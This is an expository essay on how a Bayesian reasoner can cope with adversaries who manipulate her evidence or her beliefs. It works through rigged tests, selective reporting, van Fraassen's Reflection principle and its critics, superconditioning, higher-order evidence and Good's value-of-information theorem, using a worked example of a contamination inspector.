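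*What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* warns against dismissing an unwelcome argument because its source is biased, since the facts in it are still true even if the source selected them. Someone who already knows the best case for her own side has no reason to take an opponent's argument as a sign of hidden evidence in her favour.

### An inspector who suspects the test

Usually a reasoner doesn't know the adversary's policy. Suppose the inspector thinks there is a 50% chance that someone has fixed the test so that it always reads positive, and a 50% chance that it works normally. A positive now has probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 if the batch is contaminated, and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 if it is clean. It therefore multiplies her odds by 1.5 instead of 4. After n positives in a row, the factor is

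$$\frac{0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.8^n}{0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.2^n}.$$

| Positives in a row | Contaminated, according to an unsuspecting inspector | Contaminated, according to the suspicious inspector | Test fixed, according to the suspicious inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.27 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.996 | 0.25 | 0.94 |
| 10 | over 0.99999 | 0.22 | 0.98 |

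Her probability of contamination peaks after two positives and then gradually falls back towards 0.2. As with the stuck device, a long run of positives is mostly evidence about whether the test works, because a working test gives ten in a row only about 11% of the time even when the batch is contaminated.

A negative reading can raise her probability of contamination. If it comes after five positives, it proves that nobody has rigged the test to always read positive, as she feared. She can then count the five positives in full, and her probability of contamination jumps from 0.25 to 0.985. An adversary who knew that this was the only tampering she feared could exploit it by letting one negative through.

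She could guard against that by considering a subtler adversary, who makes the test read positive four times in five at random, as a working test would on a contaminated batch. If she gives this adversary a probability of 0.5, her odds of contamination at most double, however many readings she takes, and her probability of contamination levels off near 1/3. In general, if she gives probability s to an adversary who would imitate the evidence for a claim whether or not the claim is true, that evidence can multiply her odds by at most 1/s. If she gives the adversary a probability of only 1%, her probability of contamination can still reach about 0.96.

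The cap protects her from a rigged test, but it also stops her from learning from a sound one. If the batch is contaminated and the test works, her suspicion of the test still keeps her probability of contamination at about 1/3 forever.

*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) makes the same kind of calculation for tests that fail without an adversary. In one example, a laboratory test for whether a Roman pot came from Britain or Italy errs 30% of the time. In 1% of pots, the manufacturer has added the trace element that the test detects, so the test comes out positive 90% of the time wherever the pot came from. Confidence in a British origin peaks after five positives, then falls back towards one half with further positives. If the test can still discriminate slightly between origins on those pots, confidence eventually rises again after falling.

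Gunn and colleagues apply the same model to police line-ups, using error rates from experiments with witnesses. If one line-up in a hundred is biased towards the suspect, and the probability of guilt is 50% before any witness testifies, no number of unanimous witnesses can make guilt 95% probable. Even if only one line-up in ten thousand is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three. They connect this with a rule of ancient Jewish law, under which a court acquitted a defendant if all its judges voted to condemn. These results assume that a biased line-up affects every witness in the same way, and Gunn and colleagues admit that the police might run the procedure correctly for some witnesses and badly for others.

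Agreement between sources has the opposite effect when they fail independently. *A defense of Columbo* (2010), an introduction to probabilistic reasoning in forensics, considers several equally unreliable witnesses and finds that those who agree make one another more believable. If two agree and a third contradicts them, each of the two ends up with an 83% probability of having told the truth, and the third with 76%. The suspicious inspector would therefore learn more from a few readings on unconnected kits than from a hundred on the same kit, unless the adversary could have reached all the unconnected kits.

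### Whether updating can do harm

An inspector can't expect to do better by ignoring evidence that an adversary may have tampered with, provided that she is right about how the adversary behaves. Suppose that her beliefs are scored for accuracy under a proper scoring rule, which means that she maximises her expected score by stating her real credence. The adversary chooses how to tamper so as to lower that score. In a Nash equilibrium, each side's strategy is a best reply to the other's. The inspector could always stick to her prior, so her equilibrium strategy must give her at least as high an expected score as doing that would, calculated from her own prior.

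The argument still works if the adversary may be absent or succeeds only some of the time. It also applies to non-Bayesians, since any player who can refuse to play has the same guarantee. Probability theory adds that, under a proper scoring rule, the best reply is to state the posterior that follows from the adversary's actual strategy.

The suspicious inspector shows how much this condition matters. Her error is the square of the gap between her credence and the truth, which is 1 if the batch is contaminated and 0 if it is clean. If she ignores the test and stays at 0.2, her expected error is 0.16. If someone really has fixed the test half the time, and she updates with that in mind, one reading lowers her expected error to about 0.15. If she instead updates as though the test always works, her expected error is about 0.18, which is worse than if she had ignored the test.

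### Learning from evidence that someone edits

An adversary with complete control of the readings can stop the inspector from ever learning the truth. In *Keeping in the Dark with Hard Evidence*, Bird and Frug (2025) study an adversary who has only limited control while evidence keeps arriving.

Suppose an agent runs the inspector's test twice a day and must show her exactly one of the two readings. If the batch is contaminated, both readings are positive 64% of the time, and he then has to show a positive. At least one is positive 96% of the time, so the share of positives he shows can be anything from 64% to 96%. If the batch is clean, the range is 4% to 36%. The ranges don't overlap, so whichever readings he chooses, over enough days she can tell from the share of positives whether the batch is contaminated.

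If the test is right only 60% of the time, the ranges become 0.36 to 0.84 for a contaminated batch and 0.16 to 0.64 for a clean one. An agent who knows the state of the batch can show positives half the time in either case, so the inspector will learn nothing from him. With two readings to choose from, the test has to be right more than about 71% of the time to rule this out. Extra readings help the agent. The inspector's original test would still protect her if he picked one reading out of three, but not out of four.

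Bird and Frug call their general result the manipulation-proof law of large numbers. In each state of the world, there are certain long-run distributions of reports that the agent could produce. If no two states have a distribution in common, the reasoner's beliefs converge to the truth whatever the agent does or knows. But if a set of states has more than one distribution in common, the agent can produce any spread of long-run beliefs over those states that has finitely many values and averages to the reasoner's prior.

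So a small increase in the agent's freedom can take him from no lasting influence to as much as the prosecutor had. He does this by using the long-run share of positives as his report. With the 60% test, for instance, he can show 55% positives if the batch is contaminated. If it is clean, he shows 55% with probability 1/4 and 45% otherwise. An inspector who knows this policy and sees the share settle at 55% will end up assigning probability 0.5 to contamination. This happens 40% of the time, the most the p/t bound allows.

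The guarantee of learning holds only if the underlying samples are independent draws from a fixed distribution in each state, there are finitely many possible states and reports, and the reasoner knows how the samples arise and which reports the rules permit. It does not cover how quickly she learns, and the agent may be able to slow her down considerably. But she needs to know only the limits on what he can do, not his policy, and a regulator or auditor might be able to establish those limits.

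The result also covers some forgery. Suppose each reading is right with probability φ, and the agent gets a chance to forge it with probability r. The reasoner learns the truth if φ(1 − r) is greater than 1/2. With her 80% test, the inspector therefore learns the truth if the agent gets a chance to forge less than 37.5% of her readings.

The agent doesn't need to start out better informed, either. In another example, a bureaucrat wants to prevent a reform, and neither he nor the politician he reports to knows at first which reform would be right. Each period he sees two signals, each correct 60% of the time, and must show her one. For seven periods he picks at random. By then he has privately seen enough of the other signals to make all his later reports uninformative, so her probability that either reform is the right one always stays between 0.055 and 0.945. If she needs 95% confidence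 to act, she will keep the status quo forever, even though he keeps showing her genuine signals.

### Reasoners who suspect nothing

An inspector who has never considered tampering isn't fully ideal, because she gives zero probability to the process that produces her evidence. Even if her arithmetic is faultless, an adversary who controls the display can always show her five positives and raise her probability to 0.996, as in the table. The p/t bound no longer limits him, because she computes it with the wrong probabilities.

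An adversary can mislead a reasoner without lying, by choosing which evidence to report. As *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her* points out, a coin that lands heads 99% of the time will still land tails about 100 times in 10,000 flips. Someone who reports only those tails can convince a trusting listener that the coin heavily favours tails.

In *Deception through Half-Truths*, Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik (2019) study how much an adversary can mislead an observer when it can only hide true observations. The observer sees some facts about the present and uses Bayes' rule to predict the future. The adversary may mask some of these facts before she looks, and she treats a masked fact as merely missing. They prove that in some situations masking alone can make her prediction almost as wrong as any prediction could be.

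A shipment of 1,000 crates illustrates their construction. Each crate is independently contaminated with probability 0.0069, so there is a 99.9% chance that at least one is contaminated. Suppose that seven are, and the supplier removes the records for exactly those seven. The inspector sees 993 clean crates and seven blanks. If she thinks the blanks are random gaps, she gives each missing crate a 99.3% chance of being clean, and the whole shipment about a 95% chance. An inspector who knew that the supplier would hide only contaminated crates would be certain that the shipment was not clean.

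This is a worst case, and in many situations an adversary can do far less. He also has to work out which facts to hide. Estornell and colleagues prove that, in general, no efficient algorithm can come within any polynomial factor of the best choice unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. However, if future probabilities depend linearly on the present facts, he can efficiently find the best set to hide. If they depend only on how many facts of a certain kind hold, approximate methods did well in their experiments.

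They also answer the objection that no rational observer would overlook an adversary. One of their examples is trading algorithms that learned from an exchange's list of pending orders, so other traders could fool them by placing fake orders. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020) measured the effect of such an oversight on a simple Bayesian spam filter. When spammers added one word common in legitimate mail to each message, the share of spam that the filter missed rose from 19% to 50% on average.

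### What the protection depends on

The judge, the suspicious inspector and the inspector with 1,000 crates all see evidence that someone chose in order to mislead them. Those who do well interpret it correctly because their model of the world includes the person who chose it. They don't have to work out his particular trick if they have given some probability to what he is actually doing or, in Bird and Frug's setting, if they know the limits on what he could do.

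An adversary who works only through evidence can't remove that model from the inspector's hypotheses. Conditionalization reduces a hypothesis's probability to zero only when the evidence rules it out, and evidence produced by his real policy can't rule out that policy. He can produce evidence that makes her trust him more, but the bound on false beliefs limits how often. Suppose she starts at even odds on whether someone controls the test, and has the right account of how he would behave. If someone does control it, he can bring her to 99% confidence that the test is honest at most one time in 99.

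An adversary who can alter her prior faces no such limit. He can set her suspicion to zero every time, and then five positives take her to 0.996 instead of 0.25. If he can alter her update rule, he doesn't have to remove the suspicion, because she could count each positive at full strength while still believing that the test is almost certainly fixed.

Not every internal manipulation does this sort of damage. If the adversary only raises her probability of contamination to 0.8 and doesn't change her suspicion of the test, five positives increase it just to 0.84. Her starting probability is wrong, but she still interprets the readings sensibly.

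One could fairly object that an unsuspecting inspector has no protection from evidence manipulation either, so the important difference is between reasoners who have considered the adversary and those who haven't. This is partly right, and it makes "he can only affect what she sees" a weak reassurance about a reasoner with a narrow set of hypotheses. Considering every adversary is also hard. Game theorists usually assume that both sides know each other's aims and options, which Rios Insua and colleagues think is unrealistic when adversaries try to hide them. They propose that the defender instead assign probabilities to the attacker's aims and abilities, but they note that modelling what the attacker believes about the defender, and what he thinks she believes about him, can lead to an infinite hierarchy of beliefs.

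A reasoner can prepare for evidence manipulation before the adversary arrives, and the adversary can't undo her preparations by showing her evidence. She can try to prepare for manipulation of her reasoning in the same way, by giving some probability to the hypothesis that somebody has altered her prior. But that probability is part of her prior, so the adversary may be able to change it too.

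## How a reasoner could tell learning from tampering

The inspector can prepare for an attack on her reasoning only if she knows which changes of belief to accept. In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a principle, Reflection, under which she would accept all of them, because it requires a reasoner to treat her future self as an expert. Write $P_0$ for her probabilities now and $P_1$ for her probabilities at some later time. For any claim A and any number r,

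$$P_0(A \mid P_1(A) = r) = r.$$

Supposing that she will be 70% confident of contamination tomorrow, she should be 70% confident of it now. Her present confidence should therefore equal the average of her possible levels of confidence tomorrow, as in conservation of expected evidence. But that theorem covers only reasoners who will conditionalize, whereas van Fraassen meant Reflection as a norm for everyone, however their future beliefs come about.

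### A drug instead of evidence

David Christensen objected to Reflection in 1991 with an imaginary drug, LSQ, which makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. Someone who is sure she will take it is also sure she will have this belief tomorrow, so Reflection requires her to be 99% confident now, even though taking LSQ is no evidence that anyone can fly.

The inspector has the same problem even when the risk is much smaller. She gives contamination a probability of 0.2 and expects no new evidence before tomorrow, but she thinks there is a 10% chance that somebody will slip her a drug that sets her belief to 0.9. Her expected belief tomorrow is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.27, which violates Reflection. She can't fix this by moving to 0.27, because she would then stay at 0.27 if nobody drugged her, and her expected belief would rise to 0.333. Her current belief equals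 her expected belief only if it is already 0.9. Reflection would therefore require her to adopt the belief the drug would give her if there were any chance of being drugged, however small.

If she learns today that her belief will be 0.9 tomorrow, she should keep it at 0.2 today. She has learned only that she will take the drug, which she considers no more likely if the batch is contaminated than if it is clean.

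Van Fraassen (1995) compared such cases to the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that the sirens would rob him of his judgement. According to Spohn's *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle* (2023), van Fraassen replied that the reasoner's epistemic self ceases to exist in these cases, so Reflection has no exceptions. Spohn finds this a strange way to defend the principle. It also doesn't help the inspector, who would still have to work out which changes of belief her epistemic self survives.

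### Correcting for an expected distortion

Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, restricts the principle instead. Under Qualified Reflection, a reasoner has to obey Reflection only if she is certain that she will conditionalize on whatever she learns and that the evidence she comes to accept will be true. Briggs derives this from the probability axioms and three idealizing assumptions: the reasoner knows her present beliefs, she will learn exactly one item from a fixed list of incompatible possibilities, and she is certain that conditionalization is the right way to update.

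LSQ could break either condition. If it pushes her confidence above what her evidence supports, she will fail to conditionalize. If it makes her hallucinate a voice from heaven telling her that she can fly, she may conditionalize perfectly on something that never happened. A rigged display need not break either condition, as long as the inspector takes her evidence to be "the display reads positive" and has allowed for the rigging.

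The restricted principle can still conflict with common intuitions. Briggs discusses a scientist at a small-town university who thinks she has strong evidence for a groundbreaking hypothesis, but who knows that most scientists in her position come to doubt their discoveries within three months, and with good reason. Many people feel she should stand by her hypothesis until the contrary evidence arrives. Briggs thinks that if she expects to respond correctly to true and non-misleading evidence, she should doubt the hypothesis already.

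Few people are certain that they will always conditionalize. For everyone else Briggs offers Distorted Reflection:

$$P_0(A \mid P_1(A) = r) = r - D_r, \qquad D_r = \sum_W \big[r - P_0(A \mid W)\big]\,\frac{P_0(W)}{P_0(P_1(A) = r)}.$$

Each W is a way the reasoner might arrive at the belief r, in which she receives a particular piece of evidence and ends up at r. The term in square brackets is r minus the belief that W would justify, judged by her present probabilities. The fraction is the probability of W given that she ends up at r. So $D_r$ is how much too high she expects r to be, and it is negative if she expects r to be too low.

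The inspector expects no evidence, so there is only one W in her case. It would justify a belief of 0.2, so $D_r$ is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, and her present belief should be 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2. If a rival used the drug only on inspectors with clean batches, W would justify a belief of 0 and $D_r$ would be 0.9. If she then learned that she was going to be 90% confident of contamination, she could be certain that the batch was clean.

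The formula is more useful when a belief of 0.9 could have a legitimate cause. Suppose the inspector has sent a sample to a laboratory whose test is positive for 72% of contaminated batches and 2% of clean ones. A positive result should raise her belief that the batch is contaminated from 0.2 to 0.9, and a negative result should lower it to 0.067. If somebody drugs her, her belief will be 0.9 whatever the laboratory finds.

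| Chance of the drug | How much too high she expects 0.9 to be | What she should believe now, if she learns she will be at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 1% | 0.04 | 0.86 |
| 10% | 0.29 | 0.61 |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 100% | 0.70 | 0.20 |

So an inspector who is nearly sure of her future reasoning should come close to obeying Reflection.

Persuasion can distort beliefs as a drug can, though less severely. In another of Briggs's cases, taken from Patrick Maher, a magician called Persi will tell you how a fair coin landed. You are 90% sure that he knows, but he is so eloquent that you will end up believing him completely. If he reports heads, the probability that the coin landed heads is 0.95, because he is right half the time even when he is guessing. So if you learn beforehand that you will become certain of heads, your credence in heads should rise only to 0.95.

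Distorted Reflection is safe to use because it follows from the probability axioms alone. Briggs compares it to Bayes' theorem, which also expresses a quantity that is hard to compute in terms of easier ones. But the inspector can't detect anything with the formula alone. She has to supply the chance of the drug and the proper effect of each piece of evidence, and both come from her present beliefs. A $D_r$ near zero doesn't prove that the reasoning is sound, since she may expect serious errors in both directions without knowing which are more likely.

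### The bookmaker and the drug

Van Fraassen's argument for Reflection was a Dutch book against anyone who violates it. The inspector thinks the batch has a 0.2 probability of being contaminated and the drug has a 10% chance of taking hold, and there is no laboratory test. Today a bookmaker pays her $20 for a ticket worth $100 if the batch is contaminated, and they agree to cancel the sale unless the drug takes hold. In a side bet, she pays him $7 if the drug doesn't take hold, and he pays her $63 if it does. She considers both deals fair. If the drug doesn't take hold, the sale is cancelled and he wins $7. If it does, she thinks the ticket is worth $90 and buys it back at that price. He then makes $70 on the ticket and pays out $63, so he is again $7 ahead.

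This is awkward because the usual defence of conditionalization is a Dutch book of almost the same form. If a sure loss doesn't show that the inspector is irrational when she refuses to trust her drugged self, it is not obvious why it should show that somebody who fails to conditionalize is irrational. Christensen responded by rejecting Dutch books whose bets take place at different times. Two people who disagree can also jointly lose money to a bookmaker without either being irrational, so he saw no reason why one person's earlier and later beliefs should have to cohere. Briggs thinks this rejects too much, because nobody can plan or draw inferences without some coherence over time.

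Briggs distinguishes incoherence from self-doubt. Someone who believes both a claim and its negation is incoherent, while someone who believes that she holds contradictory beliefs is only doubting herself, and may be right. To find out which of the two a Dutch book exposes, Briggs takes the bets that the reasoner's actual beliefs recommend and asks whether those same bets would lose in every possible situation, including situations where the reasoner believes something else.

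If the inspector stays sober, her beliefs support the two deals she made today but no repurchase. If she had taken the drug and the batch were clean, those two deals would earn her $83: $63 from the side bet and the $20 she got for selling a worthless ticket. The bookmaker's profit was guaranteed only because her willingness to trade would have changed along with her beliefs. By contrast, the bets against someone who fails to conditionalize depend on evidence about the world, so that person loses in every situation, provided she can't be mistaken about the evidence. On this view, the inspector is reasonably doubting herself, and the argument for conditionalization stands.

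*Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) supports the same division with a different argument. If we don't assume that reasoners are infallible, someone who conditionalizes but violates Reflection faces no sure loss, whereas someone who uses another update rule still does. Mahtani, in *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, agrees about Reflection but leaves the case of conditionalization open. She counts a reasoner as incoherent only if the bets would lose under every interpretation of the claims involved. The Dutch books for the probability axioms meet this standard, but the one for Reflection does not.

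### What one change of belief can reveal

So far the inspector has expected the drug. If she doesn't, she or an observer might hope to recognise tampering from the change of belief itself. Asking what she learned won't always help, because people often learn things they can't put into words, such as the colour of a chair in a dim room. In 1982 Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell worked out when a change of belief could have come from learning something, whether or not the reasoner has the concepts to state it.

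Their method, superconditioning, embeds the reasoner's possibilities in a larger space, where they keep their old probabilities but there are extra propositions too. The question is whether conditionalizing on one of these would produce her new beliefs. If P is the old probability function and P′ the new one, this is possible exactly when there is some fixed number B such that

$$P'(\omega) \le B\,P(\omega) \quad \text{for every possibility } \omega.$$

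There has to be a limit because conditionalizing on E divides the probability of whatever survives by the probability of E, so no possibility's probability can grow by a factor of more than 1/P(E). Conversely, as long as the growth is bounded, we can always construct an E that would produce the same change. When the drug takes the inspector from 0.2 to 0.9, the probability of contamination grows by a factor of 4.5. Let E be a proposition that is certain to be true if the batch is contaminated and has a 1 in 36 chance of being true if it is clean. Its probability is 0.2 + 0.8/36, or 1/4.5, and conditionalizing on it takes her to exactly 0.9. Somebody who saw only her beliefs before and after could not tell the drug from a message with that content.

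With finitely many possibilities, the condition fails only if a probability rises from zero, so no other single change of belief can reveal tampering. Even a rise from zero is ambiguous, because it also happens when an inspector who had given no probability to a stuck device later thinks of that possibility herself.

### The beliefs she might have had

A set of possible changes is more informative than a single one. Huttegger (2024), in *Superconditioning*, extends the theorem to all the beliefs $P_1, \dots, P_n$ that a reasoner might end up with. A larger space can represent them as the results of learning which member of a set of incompatible propositions is true, if and only if her prior is an average of them:

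$$P(\omega) = \sum_i B_i\,P_i(\omega), \quad \text{with } B_i \ge 0 \text{ and } \sum_i B_i = 1.$$

The weight $B_i$ is the probability, in the larger space, of the proposition that leads to $P_i$. If someone has arranged for the inspector to end up at either 0.5 or 0.9, no weights can bring the average down to 0.2, so no source of information could have that range of effects on her.

The condition is weaker than it looks, because the weights needn't be the reasoner's own probabilities for her future beliefs. The inspector who will be either at 0.2 or, if drugged, at 0.9 satisfies it with a weight of 1 on the first belief and 0 on the second. Huttegger shows that the weights are fixed if she has probabilities for which belief she will end up with and each of her possible future selves is certain of its own beliefs. The weights must then be 0.9 and 0.1, so the average is 0.27 rather than her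 current 0.2, and the drug case fails the condition. Under these assumptions, Huttegger's condition yields ordinary Reflection.

An adversary could still keep the average of her possible future beliefs in contamination at 0.2. If he adds a 35% chance of a second drug that sets her belief to 0, leaving a 55% chance of no drug, the average is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.35 × 0 + 0.55 × 0.2 = 0.2. To catch him, she has to consider each possible future belief separately and judge how likely contamination is if she ends up with that belief. Given that her belief will be 0.9, she still thinks contamination is only 0.2 likely.

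Huttegger holds that a change of belief is rational learning only if a larger space exists. For reasoners with beliefs about their own future beliefs, he also requires that they expect a learning experience to make their beliefs more accurate and their decisions better, and that it leave their beliefs coherent over time. Each of these requirements leads to Reflection. He doesn't claim that the existence of a larger space is sufficient, since the propositions in it may be mathematical inventions with no evidence behind them. In his example, a reasoner has two possible future states of mind, and in each she is 90% sure that she is in the other. It is easy to find a prior that is an average of the two, so the change meets the condition, even though in either state she would be systematically wrong about which one she is in.

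There may also be false alarms. Imagine someone who always recognises her friend when she sees him but learns nothing from seeing a stranger. If each is equally likely to come in, her credence that it is her friend will either rise to 1 or stay at 0.5, so she expects it to average 0.75 even though no one has tampered with her. Whether she has learned anything in the ordinary sense is controversial. Huttegger cites Bernhard Salow's argument that such evidence would let people design inquiries to favour a conclusion they like. Huttegger takes this as a reason, though not a decisive one, to doubt that the whole arrangement counts as learning.

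An auditor can apply a related test without knowing the inspector's prior. Suppose every probability of contamination she might have held on Monday was 0.5 or more, and every one she might hold on Tuesday is 0.4 or less. She would then be certain to want a $45 ticket that pays $100 if the batch is contaminated on Monday, and certain to refuse it on Tuesday. Huttegger shows that no single prior could have led to both sets of beliefs by conditionalization. But the auditor needs to know all the beliefs she might have held on each day, not just the two she did hold.

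### After the drug has worked

Every version of Reflection starts from the reasoner's present beliefs, so it helps against tampering that she foresees. An inspector who knows about the drug in advance can write down her belief of 0.2, ask a colleague to handle the batch, or refuse the coffee. Once the drug has worked, her present belief is 0.9, and if she expects nothing further to happen, her expected future belief is also 0.9, so she passes the test. If somebody then offers her an antidote that would return her to 0.2, she will see it as a drug that changes beliefs without evidence, and both advocates and critics of Reflection would let her refuse to be guided by it.

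Spohn also proposes a backward-looking principle for people who have forgotten something or had their judgement clouded. A reasoner in the worse state should defer to her earlier one, so if her degree of belief in something was 0.2 yesterday, it should be 0.2 now. If she can't remember what it was, she should average the degrees of belief she might have had, weighting each by how likely she now thinks it is that she had it. Spohn argues that every change is either for the better or for the worse, so either the forward-looking or the backward-looking principle always applies. Both can apply only if the belief stayed the same.

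The inspector has to decide for herself which one applies. Spohn deliberately leaves this to her, to keep disputes about gut feelings and epiphanies separate from the principles. This is a serious gap for a victim of tampering. If the drug also convinces her that she has had a flash of insight, she will regard her present state as the better one and keep her 0.9. Briggs describes a milder version of the problem. You are thinking of joining a university whose professors all hold that people may choose what to believe, and you expect to come out 90% confident that God exists. You should defer to your future self if you think the university will teach you to notice evidence you now miss, but not if you think it will ruin your standards.

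A mixture of tampering and learning is harder still. Suppose the drug raises the inspector's degree of belief from 0.2 to 0.9, and she then gets a genuine negative reading from her test kit, which divides her odds by 4 and leaves her at 0.69. She should instead be at 0.059, the belief she would have reached if she had seen the reading without the drug. Staying at 0.69 would keep the drug's effect, and going back to 0.2 would throw away the reading. She can work out the right figure because she knows her old prior and the strength of the test. Spohn points out that in general the reasoner has to speculate about what she would have believed in circumstances that never arose, and he leaves that problem unsolved.

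### Doubting one's own reasoning

Higher-order evidence is information about the quality of one's own thinking, or about what one's evidence supports. Christensen's examples, some of which Spohn repeats, include a thinker who draws a conclusion in the usual way and then learns that she may be suffering from hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs judgement. Spohn treats these examples as further mixtures. The thinker can't rely on her conclusion, but if she goes back to her earlier opinion, she ignores the evidence she has received since.

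In *Evidence*, Dorst (2016) sorts the replies into three camps. Splitters hold that first-order evidence and higher-order evidence answer separate questions, so a person can rationally believe a claim while believing that her evidence doesn't support it. Mergers find that combination absurd and conclude that a rational reasoner is always certain of what her evidence supports. Bridgers allow her to be uncertain about this, but hold that the uncertainty should affect what she believes about the claim. Only a bridger can say that the thinker who may have hypoxia should rationally become less confident because of that possibility.

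Dorst, a bridger, illustrates the position with three engineers who have the same evidence about whether a plane is safe. Hiedi is 90% confident, Lois is 50% confident, and Mil, who can't tell which of them has read the evidence correctly, settles on 70%. Mil's compromise seems reasonable, but Reflection rules out her kind of uncertainty if we apply it to what the evidence supports now. Dorst derives this from a theorem by the economist Dov Samet, which implies that a reasoner who satisfies Reflection must be certain that there is never room for doubt about what she ought to believe.

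The philosopher Adam Elga argued that the fault arises because learning what you should believe gives you new information. If Mil learns that 70% was the right response all along, she also learns that Hiedi was wrong. Only respect for Hiedi had kept her as high as 70%, so she should now drop to 60%. Under Elga's revised principle, a reasoner therefore updates the correct probabilities on the news that they are correct before adopting them.

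Dorst objects that Elga's principle permits evidence that is sure to mislead. For example, a clock without numerals has one hand, which points to one of twelve positions, and a glance narrows the position down to the true one and its two neighbours. If the hand is at 2, your evidence leaves 1, 2 and 3 open, so it makes an odd position 2/3 likely, although 2 is even. The evidence favours the wrong answer at every other position too, so you could know before looking that it would mislead you about whether the position is odd or even.

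Dorst proposes a replacement called Trust. Given that the evidence makes a claim at least t likely, a reasoner should consider the claim at least t likely, and this should still hold whatever further information we add. Trust allows Mil's doubts but rules out the clock case. According to Dorst, it holds exactly when a reasoner can expect evidence to improve her beliefs and decisions.

According to Trust, a victim of tampering should follow what the evidence supports, but her difficulty is that she may be wrong about what that is. She could instead treat her own conclusion as an instrument reading. *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007) recommends something similar for our past and future selves, placing them with other advisors somewhere between gurus, to whom we should defer entirely, and fools, whom we should ignore. An inspector who has a confidence of 0.9 and has lost the laboratory's report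 can use the table above. If she thinks one inspector in ten received the drug, she should lower her confidence to 0.61.

An adversary can exploit this remedy without tampering with an inspector's reasoning. If he spreads a false rumour that half of all inspectors were drugged, an inspector whose 0.9 came from a genuine positive will lower her confidence to 0.30. In a case that Briggs takes from Frank Arntzenius, monks toss a coin to decide whether you travel to Shangri-la through the mountains or by sea, and if you go by sea they will replace your memories with memories of the mountains. You go through the mountains and nobody touches your memory. When you arrive, you should still be only 50% confident that you came through the mountains, since you would remember the same thing either way. Christensen (2007), in *Does Murphy's Law Apply in Epistemology?*, asks whether even a flawless reasoner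 could be sure that she was flawless. If she couldn't, she would be open to this kind of doubt however reliable she was.

The inspector must also be able to carry out the correction. She can get from 0.9 to 0.61 if the drug altered only her belief about the batch and left her arithmetic, her memory of the laboratory's error rates and her estimate of the risk intact. But if an adversary has inverted her update rule for all evidence, she will treat a truthful warning that he has done so as evidence that he hasn't.

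## Why guarantees for ideal reasoners fail for approximate ones

Suppose nobody has tampered with the inspector's reasoning, but it was never quite right. She reads the display correctly, has a sound prior and the right table of error rates, and sees everything that her evidence implies, yet she gives each reading slightly too much or too little weight. The limits on an adversary who controls only her evidence come from proofs about reasoners who conditionalize. A small error in her updating loosens some of those limits only slightly but removes others altogether.

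### When free evidence is worth refusing

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that a reasoner who maximises expected utility never expects to lose by looking at free evidence before she decides. Evidence is free if it costs nothing to get and changes neither her options nor their value. Frank Ramsey had the result earlier in an unpublished note, and Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds another forerunner in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

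Write EU(a) for the expected utility of an action a by her present probabilities, and EU(a | E) for its expected utility by the same probabilities conditional on E. The theorem is

$$\sum_E P(E)\,\max_a EU(a \mid E) \;\ge\; \max_a EU(a).$$

The proof starts with the action that looks best before she has any evidence. Its expected utility now is the average of its expected utilities given each thing she might learn. Whatever she learns, that action will still be available, so the best action then will have at least as high an expected utility. Averaging over what she might learn gives the inequality.

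The left-hand side is the value of looking only if she then chooses the action that maximises EU(a | E). But she will actually choose the action with the highest expected utility under her new probabilities. If those differ from her old probabilities conditional on E, her choice can be worse than the one she would have made without looking.

Suppose the inspector can release a batch, quarantine it or destroy it, with these payoffs relative to releasing it:

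| | Contaminated | Clean |
|---|---|---|
| Release | $0 | $0 |
| Quarantine | +$20 | −$10 |
| Destroy | +$60 | −$80 |

At her prior of 0.2, she should release the batch. A positive reading should raise her probability to 0.5, where quarantining the batch is worth $5 on average and destroying it loses $10. After a negative reading, she should still release it. The test comes back positive 32% of the time, so it is worth $1.60 to an inspector who conditionalizes.

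If she now squares every likelihood ratio, a positive result multiplies her odds by 16 instead of 4 and raises her probability to 0.8, which makes destroying the batch look like the best option. The true expected value of destroying it is still −$10, so the test costs her $3.20 on average, and she would do better not to look at the result.

Neth, in *Rational Aversion to Information*, points out that Good's proof requires the reasoner not only to update correctly but to be certain beforehand that she will. If the inspector thinks there is a chance ε that she will square the ratio, she values the test at 1.60(1 − ε) − 3.20ε dollars, which is negative once ε exceeds one third. She should then refuse the test even if she would in fact have updated correctly. In one of Neth's own cases, Ann can see the first of two coin tosses before betting on the second. The tosses are independent, so seeing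 the first cannot help her bet, and any chance that she will commit the gambler's fallacy is a reason not to look.

Neth argues that even a rational person should not simply trust herself to update rationally, because whether she will is an empirical matter, like whether she will have a stroke. If she gave updating irrationally a probability of zero, conditionalization could never raise it, even if she learned that she had just taken a drug that makes people prone to the gambler's fallacy.

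Neth uses this to explain why it can be sensible to avoid a manipulative person who says only true things. An ideal reasoner with an accurate model of the speaker would have nothing to lose by listening, but someone who expects to overreact to what the speaker says could end up worse off.

Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extends Good's result to reasoners who follow Jeffrey's rule, so uncertainty about the evidence itself does not cause the failure. According to *Can free evidence be bad?*, Good's result fails for some reasoners without precise probabilities.

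### Too much weight and too little

Squaring every likelihood ratio also breaks conservation of expected evidence, and so does the opposite error of taking the square root. The last column below shows the average of the inspector's possible beliefs, weighted by the correct chances of the two readings, 32% and 68%.

| Likelihood ratios | After a positive | After a negative | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
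| Correct | 0.50 | 0.059 | 0.20 |
| Squared | 0.80 | 0.015 | 0.27 |
| Square roots | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.18 |

An honest test therefore shifts the average belief of either flawed inspector. If a rival wants the inspector to suspect the batch and knows that she squares the likelihood ratio, he can benefit just by paying for the test. Both inspectors still find the truth eventually, because squaring only doubles each step in the log-odds and taking roots halves it, so the harm comes from what they do before then.

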